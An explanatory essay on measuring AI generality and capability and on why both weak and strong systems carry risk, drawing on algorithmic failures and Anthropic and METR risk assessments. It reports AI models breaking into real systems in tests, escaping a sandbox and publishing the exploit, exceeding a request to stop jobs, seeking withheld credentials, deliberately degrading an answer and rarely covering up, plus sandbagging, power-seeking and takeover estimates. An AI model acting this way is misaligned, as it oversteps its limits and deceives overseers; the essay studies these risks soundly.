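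Control scores also depend on the length of the route. An agent that always takes the same direct route through eight cells has an entropy of 3 bits and a control score of 1, half the score of the agent with the four-cell route, though both are completely predictable. On a grid of 64 cells, where the maximum entropy is 6 bits, the agent with the four-cell route would score 4 instead of 2. Burden and Hernández-Orallo recognise that maximum entropy rises as problems get harder and suggest that control scores may need adjusting for difficulty. They also point out that an agent that can see the whole grid will score higher than one that has to search for the goal, so the measure partly reflects how much an agent can see.

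They report no experiment in the grid world. They predict that a random walker would have medium generality, low capability and very low control, and that an agent taking the best route would score high on all three. The evidence about actual agents came later, from a different environment called SafeLife.

### Steepness is not breadth

Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure of generality captures success on as many easy tasks as possible, not success in wildly different areas. Most people would call a system general if it could write a contract, diagnose a boiler fault and plan a holiday, but a steep curve doesn't guarantee that kind of range.

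A narrow system can have a much higher generality score than people do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 12 programs from the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship and measured the difficulty of each game by the opponent's final score. The programs' average normalised generality was 0.73, because they mostly beat weaker opponents and lost to stronger ones. The people who solved mazes averaged 0.31. These scores measure how orderly each group's results were on its own test, so they don't show that a chess program is more general than a person.

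A researcher can get closer to the ordinary meaning of generality by including many kinds of task in the pool. An agent that ignores one kind entirely will then fail some easy tasks, which makes its curve flatter. But the score still depends on which tasks the researcher includes, and on whether tasks as different as those involving contracts and boilers can be placed on the same scale of difficulty.

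### Who decides what is difficult?

Even within a single kind of task, a different measure of difficulty can change how programs rank. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species. Under one measure, a flower is difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. Under another, it is difficult if a decision tree needs many steps to identify it. A neural network was the most capable program by the first measure, and a linear discriminant, a much older statistical technique, was the most capable by the second. More capable programs tended to be less general under the first measure (a correlation of −0.32), but there was a weak tendency in the opposite direction under the second (0.11).

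The definition of difficulty matters for risk because a claim such as "more capable systems are less general" could be true of a set of programs under one definition and false of the same programs under another.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) treats language models as test-takers and uses IRT to estimate the difficulty of each question from their answers. An exam board can test many thousands of students, but there are far fewer distinct models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

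The scale can also shift when the set of models changes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that someone could add several copies of an odd system, good only at a few hard problems, and make all the other systems look odd instead. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method, makes a similar objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, an IRT-based score from the research group Epoch AI. The index puts all models on one scale that depends on which models and tests are included, and both change every few months.

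### Ability scales for large language models

The rival method is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), the most ambitious attempt so far to draw agent characteristic curves for large models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Burden and Hernández-Orallo, wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and spotting relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer.

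Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, one person in ten who could answer a question at one level could answer one at the next, so only about one person in 10,000 could answer a question at level 5. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests on every scale. They then gave the questions to 15 models and drew 18 curves for each model.

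The resulting profile can explain individual failures. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its level on the second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. Its strength in the third ability won't help.

Separate scales also show when a test is hard for reasons other than the level of skill it requires. Ten simple additions require no better arithmetic than one, but if an exercise counts as correct only when all ten are right, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of the time.

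Adding questions that a model can't answer barely changes its ability score in ADeLe. On the scale for knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would reduce the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Differences in difficulty between tests may also explain some of the disagreement about whether AI can reason. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on easy reasoning tests and below 15% on hard ones.

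Ability scores are less reliable at the top of the scale. There were few questions at level 5, and the best models still answered some of them correctly, so Zhou and colleagues had to extend the curves beyond their data. They assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption as much weight in the fit as all the real results together. Ability scores above 5, which some of the models received, therefore depend partly on this assumption. The problem will be worse for current systems that are more capable than the 15 models in the study, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1.

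The problem of defining difficulty is only partly solved. A question's level doesn't depend on which models are in the study, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. But it does depend on the wording of the scales and on GPT-4o's judgement. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. This shows that people and GPT-4o read the scales in a similar way, but not that the levels match what is difficult for a language model. The best evidence on that comes from prediction.

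Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to forecast whether a given language model would answer a question correctly, using only the question's levels. The table shows the chance that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing at random or using only the language model's average score would give 0.5.

| Questions | Forecast from ADeLe levels | Forecast by a language model trained for the job |
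|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new tests | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The levels contain useful information about which questions are difficult for models, and they remain more useful than the alternative when the questions are unfamiliar. But the forecasts are weakest on unfamiliar questions, and the decline is steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For o1, the score for how well the forecast ranks questions falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new tests. Microsoft's summary gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but this looks like GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which doesn't measure how often the forecast is right.

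A forecast at 0.75 is much better than no forecast for someone deciding whether to trust a system with a task, but it falls well short of agent A's sharp boundary.

**Breadth.** A profile of eighteen abilities describes breadth better than one curve, because it can show that a model knows chemistry but can't follow a story. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) write that such profiles could be used to measure generality, which suggests that the measure is not yet finished. The scales cover only text, not images, navigation or robotics, and the tests included few tasks in which a model has to act and respond to the results. High scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would perform as an agent that can run programs and use the internet.

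ADeLe doesn't measure control. Zhou and colleagues ran most of the models with the randomness setting at zero, which is sensible for estimating ability but reveals little about how much a model's behaviour varies. ADeLe's scales also don't measure propensities, such as how likely a model is to break a rule when it can. Zhou and colleagues hope other researchers will add scales for these.

The measurements are also accurate only if the model performs as well as it can. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the public scales to choose which questions a capable model gets wrong, so that its results convincingly resemble a weaker model's. If the model failed at everything above a chosen level and nothing below it, its curve would look exactly like agent A's.

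## Why low capability is dangerous

A small area under an agent characteristic curve does no harm by itself. Harm becomes possible when somebody gives the system a job. The argument goes like this:

1. A system has a job that matters.
2. It can't do the job reliably.
3. People rely on it anyway.
4. Somebody comes to harm.

Michigan used an algorithm called MIDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, as Raji, Kumar and colleagues report in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). One of the people accused, Brian Russell, a father of two, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The false accusation harmed him only because the state acted on it.

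The argument also works as a formula:

Expected harm = N × f × r × c

Here N is the number of decisions, f is the share the system gets wrong, r is the share of those errors somebody acts on, and c is the average damage when they do. The system does harm only if it makes errors (f) and people act on them (r). Suppose it judges 100,000 claims and gets 20% of them wrong, and each error officials act on costs a claimant $1,000. If officials act on every result, the harm is $20 million. If they catch 95% of the errors first, it is $1 million. If nobody uses the system, the harm is zero, however many errors it makes.

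An incompetent system that nobody relies on is nearly harmless, though it can still waste money. The MD Anderson cancer centre spent $62 million on IBM's Watson, then cancelled the contracts without getting any results.

Human checks lower r only if the people doing the checking can overrule the system. In Idaho, an algorithm set limits on public assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. People could appeal, but the officials who heard the appeals said it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question a result. (People also tend to check less when a system is usually right, so r can rise as f falls.)

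### Incompetence as the main danger

Some researchers have thought that incompetence is the most important AI risk. The best-known remark to this effect is by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in a University of Washington (2015) news item. He said the problem with machines at that stage was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", not that they might get too smart and take over. By "taken over" he presumably meant that people already depended on them.

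Raji and colleagues develop the idea much further. They argue that critics of AI often assume, as the companies selling it do, that the products work. They give the example of hiring software, whose auditors mostly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, using a rule of thumb that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. The auditors rarely check whether the software can identify good employees, so a program that chose applicants by lottery would usually pass.

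Raji and colleagues studied how AI products fail, starting from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposed to be AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They then labelled the cases by cause, revising and merging the labels until they had four classes.

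| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do the job | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or omit a safety feature | Idaho's algorithm for assistance limits |
| Failures after deployment | The system meets conditions, attackers or uses that its developers didn't plan for | A search engine that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do |
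| Communication failures | Sellers overstate or misdescribe what the system can do | ScaleFactor, an "AI" accounting service in which human accountants did most of the work |

Only some of these failures would disappear if the systems were more capable. A better language model would have understood the word "not" in the advice about seizures. But no model can accurately predict crime from police records, because victims report some crimes less often than others and police record more crime in the places they patrol. Communication failures affect how much people rely on a system more than they affect what it can do. ScaleFactor's customers trusted it with their books because of what they believed it was, and some received books full of errors.

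The 283 cases show that these failures are varied and hurt people. They can't show how often AI fails, because journalists have little reason to report on software that works. They also can't show that incompetence is the main danger, because Raji and colleagues chose cases in which the technology had failed.

Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of a very intelligent system "extremely premature". They argued that AI has to work at all before it can be dangerous by working too well. That was reasonable in 2022, but it is much less convincing now, because the four break-ins by Claude models described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) took considerable skill.

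The argument about incompetence still holds, because a system can be excellent at one part of a job and poor at another. In those four cases, Claude hacked well but misjudged what it was hacking. The people running the tests had told it that it was in a simulation, and it discounted evidence to the contrary. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found a similar mixture when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that none of the public models METR had tried could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

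### Two documented failures

In 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* found that some international students in the UK were cheating on English tests by having other people sit them. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the tests, used voice recognition to look for recordings in which the wrong person was speaking. It examined 58,459 tests and classified about 33,900 (58%) as "invalid" and about 22,800 (39%) as "questionable", leaving fewer than 2,000 that raised no suspicion.

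A result like that might have raised doubts about the method, but the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had nobody who could validate the results and didn't get an expert opinion at that stage. It started cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests.

Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the "invalid" results, between about 340 and 10,200 of them were wrong. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won. Raji and colleagues note that only a fraction of them won by disproving the allegation of cheating, so the appeals don't settle the error rate.

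A smaller case from 2026 involves AI agents used for safety work. In July, Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had broken into any real systems during hacking tests. It had roughly 141,000 transcripts to examine and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on an "agentic" search, in which AI agents decide where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and on 30 July Anthropic publicly reported three break-ins. Staff discovered the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another system in January, which brought the total to four.

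The harm was slight. Mainly, one affected party heard the news later than it could have. But the search was for evidence of dangerous behaviour, and for some weeks people did not know that their answer was incomplete.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is weak evidence that the search worked, because a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time.

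### How foreseeable the failures are

Burden and Hernández-Orallo call the failures of incompetent systems "known unknowns". If this is right, low capability should be easier to manage than high capability, because a developer can test for the expected failure and prepare for it.

Nest Labs made a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that its owner could silence with a wave of the hand. The company recalled it in 2014 after discovering in testing that other movements might switch it off by accident.

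The people relying on a system may not know what its makers or outside experts know. Police in Las Vegas used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, though researchers in the field could have told them that bad photographs produce false matches. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers later found that its risk estimates were poorly calibrated for other hospitals. Both failures were ordinary ones that a specialist would have thought of, but they still surprised people relying on the systems.

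People can also know how a system fails without knowing how often. Everyone involved in the English test affair understood that voice recognition can lead to false accusations. They needed the error rate, but years later experts' estimates of it still differed by a factor of 30.

The cost of the worst failures may be even harder to foresee. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimate the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misalignment. The costliest 1% of sessions account for 20% of the total, and the costliest 10% for 57%. Mistakes in an average session in the top 1% therefore cost about 42 times as much as those in an average session in the bottom 90%.

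Two mathematical curves fit these costs best, but their forecasts for the most expensive sessions are very different. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the most expensive one would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other. So an operator could have records of 25,400 sessions, recognise every type of mistake in them, and still not know which of these costs to prepare for.

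"Known unknowns" fairly describes what a careful developer can learn by testing, but it poorly describes what the Home Office knew in 2015.

### Whether the deployer is to blame

A defender of these systems could argue that officials, not MIDAS or voice recognition software, took people's money and cancelled visas, and that better officials with the same software would have checked first. On this view, the danger lies in careless deployment, and calling the system dangerous excuses the officials.

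This is often correct as a point about blame, but it matters less for estimating risk. Harm requires both an unreliable system and people who rely on it, so improving either one prevents the harm, whoever is to blame. Whichever is at fault may not be the easier one to change. It may be simpler to fix one product than to train every police department that buys it.

The objection also assumes that deployers choose freely how much to rely on a system, but sellers often influence that choice. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California tested Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, by comparing photos of members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default confidence threshold, it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should accept a match only at 95% or 99% confidence. But according to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted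 the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and its advice to raise them was buried in manuals that users didn't read. At least one police customer said it hadn't known that the default needed changing.

US consumer law already treats some of this as the seller's responsibility. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. A design that implies an ability the product lacks can count as a misleading claim. This more obviously helps a disappointed customer than somebody like Russell, who bought nothing and was subject to the state's software.

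Some deployers, however, know that a system works poorly and use it anyway. New York's transport authority, the MTA, continued its facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, so more honest marketing would have made little difference.

### How weakness limits the damage

Low capability also has an advantage, because it limits what a misaligned system can achieve. To sabotage its developer, an AI model would need to find an opening, carry out a long plan and avoid being noticed. A model that can't do these things poses little threat, whatever its aims.

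Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) rely on this reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reviewed, for METR, Anthropic's claim that its models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess in October was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing.

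Low capability limits harm that takes skill, such as sabotage, but not harm from accidents. When a system fails at its job, the severity of the harm depends on the job. An Uber test car that couldn't detect a pedestrian was involved in a fatal crash. The crash required no skill, because Uber had already put the car on a public road. MIDAS was a crude system, but it harmed thousands of people because a state government had used it to judge so many.

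Even for sabotage, low capability is only briefly reassuring, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would attempt serious sabotage at one opportunity in 10,000, and that one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. The chance of successful sabotage is then one in 10 million per opportunity. If the next model attempts sabotage equally often but succeeds half the time, the chance is one in 20,000, or 500 times higher. Good evidence about a model's aims, or a safeguard that works against stronger models, would not lose its value in this way.

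In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because of Claude Opus 4's "limited capabilities". The safety margin seems to have shrunk since then. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR separately assessed the risk that AI will automate research and development in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

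It would help to know exactly where a model's abilities end. In June, METR gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but couldn't get one because too few of the tasks were hard enough. In February, most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomy were already too easy for its best model, so its judgement that the model couldn't automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this basis inadequate. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

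Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two further reasons for doubt among its limitations: models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be even a few months ahead.

These judgements have to last for about a few months. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, and it covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. By 23 September, METR (2026) had tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

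## Why high capability is dangerous

A more capable model with the wrong aims has a better chance of achieving them. If limited skill keeps a misaligned model from doing serious damage, that protection weakens as models become more capable. Capability also adds to risk even without misalignment. A more capable system gives more help to people who want to cause harm, and its behaviour is harder to foresee. People also give it more work and wider permissions because it does its job well.

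### More help for people who mean harm

Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs the skill to do it, and a capable model can supply some of that skill. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute on models released up to October 2025. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of hacking tasks at an apprentice's level. By late 2025, they completed about half, and one model had succeeded at tasks that usually require ten years of experience. Models could also write detailed laboratory instructions in seconds, a job that takes an expert several hours.

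Helping beginners can add more risk than helping experts, because there are far more beginners. Suppose 10,000 people would like to carry out some attack and only ten of them have the skill. A model that makes those ten twice as effective adds the equivalent of ten attackers, while one that enables 1% of the others adds about 100.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block them. These safeguards are improving. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, but it still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Developers can also fail to apply their safeguards. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters, a lapse that lasted until April 2026, according to The Next Web. And models that anyone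 can download and modify were only four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones, so a leading developer's safeguards may keep a dangerous ability from malicious users for less than a year.

### Behaviour that is harder to foresee

Vingean uncertainty is familiar from chess, where only a player as good as a champion program could foresee its every move. But a weaker player can predict the result. Under the Elo rating system, a player's expected score against an opponent whose rating is d points higher is

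E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player an expected score of 9%, and a gap of 800 points gives 1%. As the gap widens, the winner becomes easier to predict while the moves become harder.

An AI agent can do harm on the way to its goal, whereas in chess only the result matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff knew roughly what their models were working towards, a high score on a test, but did not foresee that the models would go through another company's servers to get it.

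This reasoning applies only where the system is better than the people trying to predict it. It also doesn't show that unforeseen moves will be harmful. An unexpected chess move, for example, hurts nobody outside the game. And people can often check work they couldn't have produced, just as checking a finished sudoku takes less skill than solving one. Checking is much harder if the harm is a side effect that nobody is looking for.

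### More work and wider permissions

A company might let a reliable model manage its payments, but not an erratic one. People also check reliable systems less closely, which can cancel out the gain in reliability. Suppose a model gets 10% of its work wrong, and a reviewer who reads everything catches nine errors in ten, so 1% of the work goes out with an error. The model's replacement gets 1% wrong, so the reviewer reads one piece in ten. Now 0.91% of the work goes out with an error, almost the same as before. If the company also gives the new model five times as much work, the number of errors that go out more than quadruples.

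Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers what would happen if one of the company's models deliberately did safety research badly. Because staff still check the model's work, Anthropic thinks the model would be unlikely to lead a priority project to a fundamentally wrong conclusion, or to more than quadruple the time it takes to implement an experiment correctly. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as its models become more reliable.

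A developer could restrict a new model to the old model's duties, but would then lose much of the benefit of having built it.

### Useful steps towards almost any goal

Most goals are easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and no interruptions. Researchers call these instrumental goals because they help a system achieve its other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable systems would pursue them unless their designers took care to prevent it. For example, he expected a chess-playing robot built without special precautions to break into other machines and resist being switched off.

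The argument can be written in four steps:

1. A system plans how to reach a goal.
2. It can work out that more resources, or more time running, would help.
3. Nothing in its goal or its training counts against getting them.
4. So it tries to get them.

Greater capability makes step 2 more likely and the attempt in step 4 more likely to succeed. The main objection is that the argument assumes an unusual kind of system that pursues a single goal consistently and without limit. Language models learn from many separate, limited tasks, and extra resources soon stop helping with a limited task. For example, a second data centre wouldn't help a model fix one bug. Similarly, money is useful to people for almost any purpose, but most people don't steal to get it.

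In AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

Anthropic has also checked whether its training rewards the pursuit of power. It asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, to score each of its training environments out of 100 for how much they rewarded power-seeking. No environment scored above 18, and staff who reviewed everything above 5 found nothing concerning. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on a model's judgement of its own training. Anthropic accepts that rewards for long-term planning could, in theory, lead to power-seeking even if every training task was harmless.

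Some behaviour fits Omohundro's account on a smaller scale. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched computers for login credentials and in several cases reached services that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic concluded that the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks and had no separate goal. The incidents therefore support the claim that a system may seek resources that help with its task, but not the claim that it will keep accumulating them.

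### One researcher's estimates

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. First, people use more capable AIs more and give them more ways to act. Second, these AIs are better at gaining power or causing problems. Third, serious misalignment itself becomes more likely. An AI that can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down could work against its developers without anyone noticing or training it out. The methods that make AIs more capable, such as training on very long tasks, may also make misalignment more likely.

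If this is right, capability could increase both the number of harmful attempts and their chance of success. The effects would also multiply, so if each of the three reasons tripled the risk, the total risk would be 27 times as high.

The author gives guesses for AIs at three levels of ability:

| Effect of the AIs on AI research | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Three times as fast | 0.25% |
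| Ten times as fast | 5% |
| Fully automated | 25% |

A guess of 5% means that the author thinks the risks from those AIs are about as bad as a 5% chance of AI taking over. The guesses assume that the developer makes no particular effort to deal with hidden misalignment. They are one person's judgement, not based on data, and the author calls them very uncertain. They reflect the author's expectation that most of the risk will arrive late and quickly, when AIs can replace much of human mental work.

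The author also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the total risk is high, because a deceptive AI still needs skill and permissions to do much damage. Such a gap is less likely if AIs keep writing out their reasoning in a form people can read, because serious misalignment might then become plausible only once AIs are already very capable and have wide permissions.

### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

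Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to its model Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. Anthropic also thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

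Anthropic explains the danger of high capability by comparing two mountaineering guides. An experienced, careful guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. People hire the experienced guide for harder climbs, and that guide can take them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain, which can add more risk than the guide's care removes.

In tests, Mythos Preview behaved deceptively less than half as often as the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. But it was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed to get through a simulated industrial network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic's staff used it widely, often letting it do more, with less supervision, than earlier models.

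In one behavioural test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model developed a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Then, without being told to, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites.

In other cases, the problem arose during ordinary work. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all the similar jobs other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, the model accidentally got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in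 fewer than one in a million transcripts from its programming tool, and none by the final version.

Anthropic had tried to catch such problems in advance by holding the first usable version back from most internal work for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen sets of checks. The worst behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. It was rare and tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to simulate.

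Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to the comparison with a guide. They argue that it makes risk look like a choice by adventurers, when the public is more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine and partly the plane itself. They are right that many of the people at risk never chose to be. But Anthropic's explanation still holds, because a better engine can also lead an airline to fly longer and riskier routes.

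#### Attempts and successes

To cause harm, a misaligned model has to attempt something harmful and succeed, so Anthropic assesses the likelihood of each separately. It uses behavioural tests, training records and internal use to estimate how likely a model is to make an attempt, and its monitoring and security to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. It then applies both estimates to six ways a model could contribute to serious harm, such as hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself to an outside server.

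For each of the six, Anthropic lists its reasons for thinking that serious harm is unlikely and rates their strength, never above "moderate". Several moderate safeguards can still give strong protection if they fail independently. Three that each fail 20% of the time would all fail at once only 0.8% of the time. But safeguards that depend on the same assumption could all fail at once, and both of Anthropic's estimates assume that Mythos Preview is not very good at hiding what it is doing. If that were wrong, the behavioural tests would be less informative and the monitoring would be easier to evade.

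Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that safety measures have to improve faster as models become more capable, because a much more capable model with the same tendencies would be riskier.

### How harm can rise while behaviour improves

The comparison with the guides can be turned into arithmetic:

Expected harm = N × a × s × c

Here N is the number of tasks, a is the share of tasks in which the model attempts something harmful, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and c is the average damage from a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model does a million tasks a year and attempts something harmful in one in 10,000. One attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success does $10,000 of damage.

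A newer model attempts something harmful in only one task out of 100,000, which is a tenfold improvement. But 20% of its attempts succeed instead of 1%, its wider permissions make each success ten times as costly, and people give it five times as much work. The change in expected harm is

5 × 1/10 × 20 × 10 = 100

so the better-behaved model does 100 times as much harm. The table shows this result and what would happen under other assumptions.

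| Case | Tasks | Attempts | Successes | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 100 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Newer model | 5 million | 50 | 10 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Newer model with the old workload and permissions | 1 million | 10 | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Newer model with safeguards that hold success at 1% | 5 million | 50 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
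| Newer model with the old workload, old permissions and those safeguards | 1 million | 10 | 0.1 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Newer model with a 2,000-fold fall in attempts per task | 5 million | 0.25 | 0.05 | $100,000 | $5,000 |

Restricting the new model's work and permissions isn't enough by itself, because harm still doubles. Safeguards that keep the success rate at 1% aren't enough by themselves either. Combining the two reduces harm to a tenth of what the older model caused. Better behaviour alone could also be enough, but attempts per task would have to fall more than 1,000-fold, to fewer than one in 10 million tasks.

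Verifying an improvement that large would be very difficult. Even at a rate of one attempt per 100,000 tasks, a test of 20,000 tasks would have an 82% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10 million, a developer would need to run about 30 million realistic tasks without a single attempt.

The formula also uses the same s for every attempt. A model that attempted harm only when it was likely to get away with it could have a very low attempt rate and a very high success rate. Tests in which it had little chance of success would make it look safer than it was.

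### The August 2026 reassessment

Anthropic's next assessment, in August 2026, uses a similar calculation. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic considers how likely it is to occur, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. The assessment adds two ways a model could contribute to disaster, by undermining research at other AI developers and by undermining decisions in major governments.

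In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that risk can be divided up like this but doubts that anyone can measure the parts. Cotra is similarly worried because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and because it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

In June, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 to give the alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low". It raised its rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's detailed arguments still pointed to "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. So the change is evidence of Anthropic's lower confidence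 about the risk more than of a measured increase.

Model 2 was an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

Much of the August argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If they aren't good at it, a model that was secretly misbehaving would probably be detected before it caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did not notice unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This is a strong objection to relying on routine monitoring, although nobody has shown that the models were hiding anything in those runs.

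Anthropic also cannot count on each new model to behave better than the last. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's alignment tests.

### Fewer mistakes and stronger defences

A capable model misreads fewer instructions and breaks fewer things by accident, so it avoids many of the harms that incompetent systems cause. If a hospital replaces a poor triage tool with a better one and changes nothing else, risk should fall, although errors don't decrease evenly across all kinds of task as models improve. Anthropic's argument that high capability is dangerous applies when people respond to the improvement by giving the model harder jobs and watching it less.

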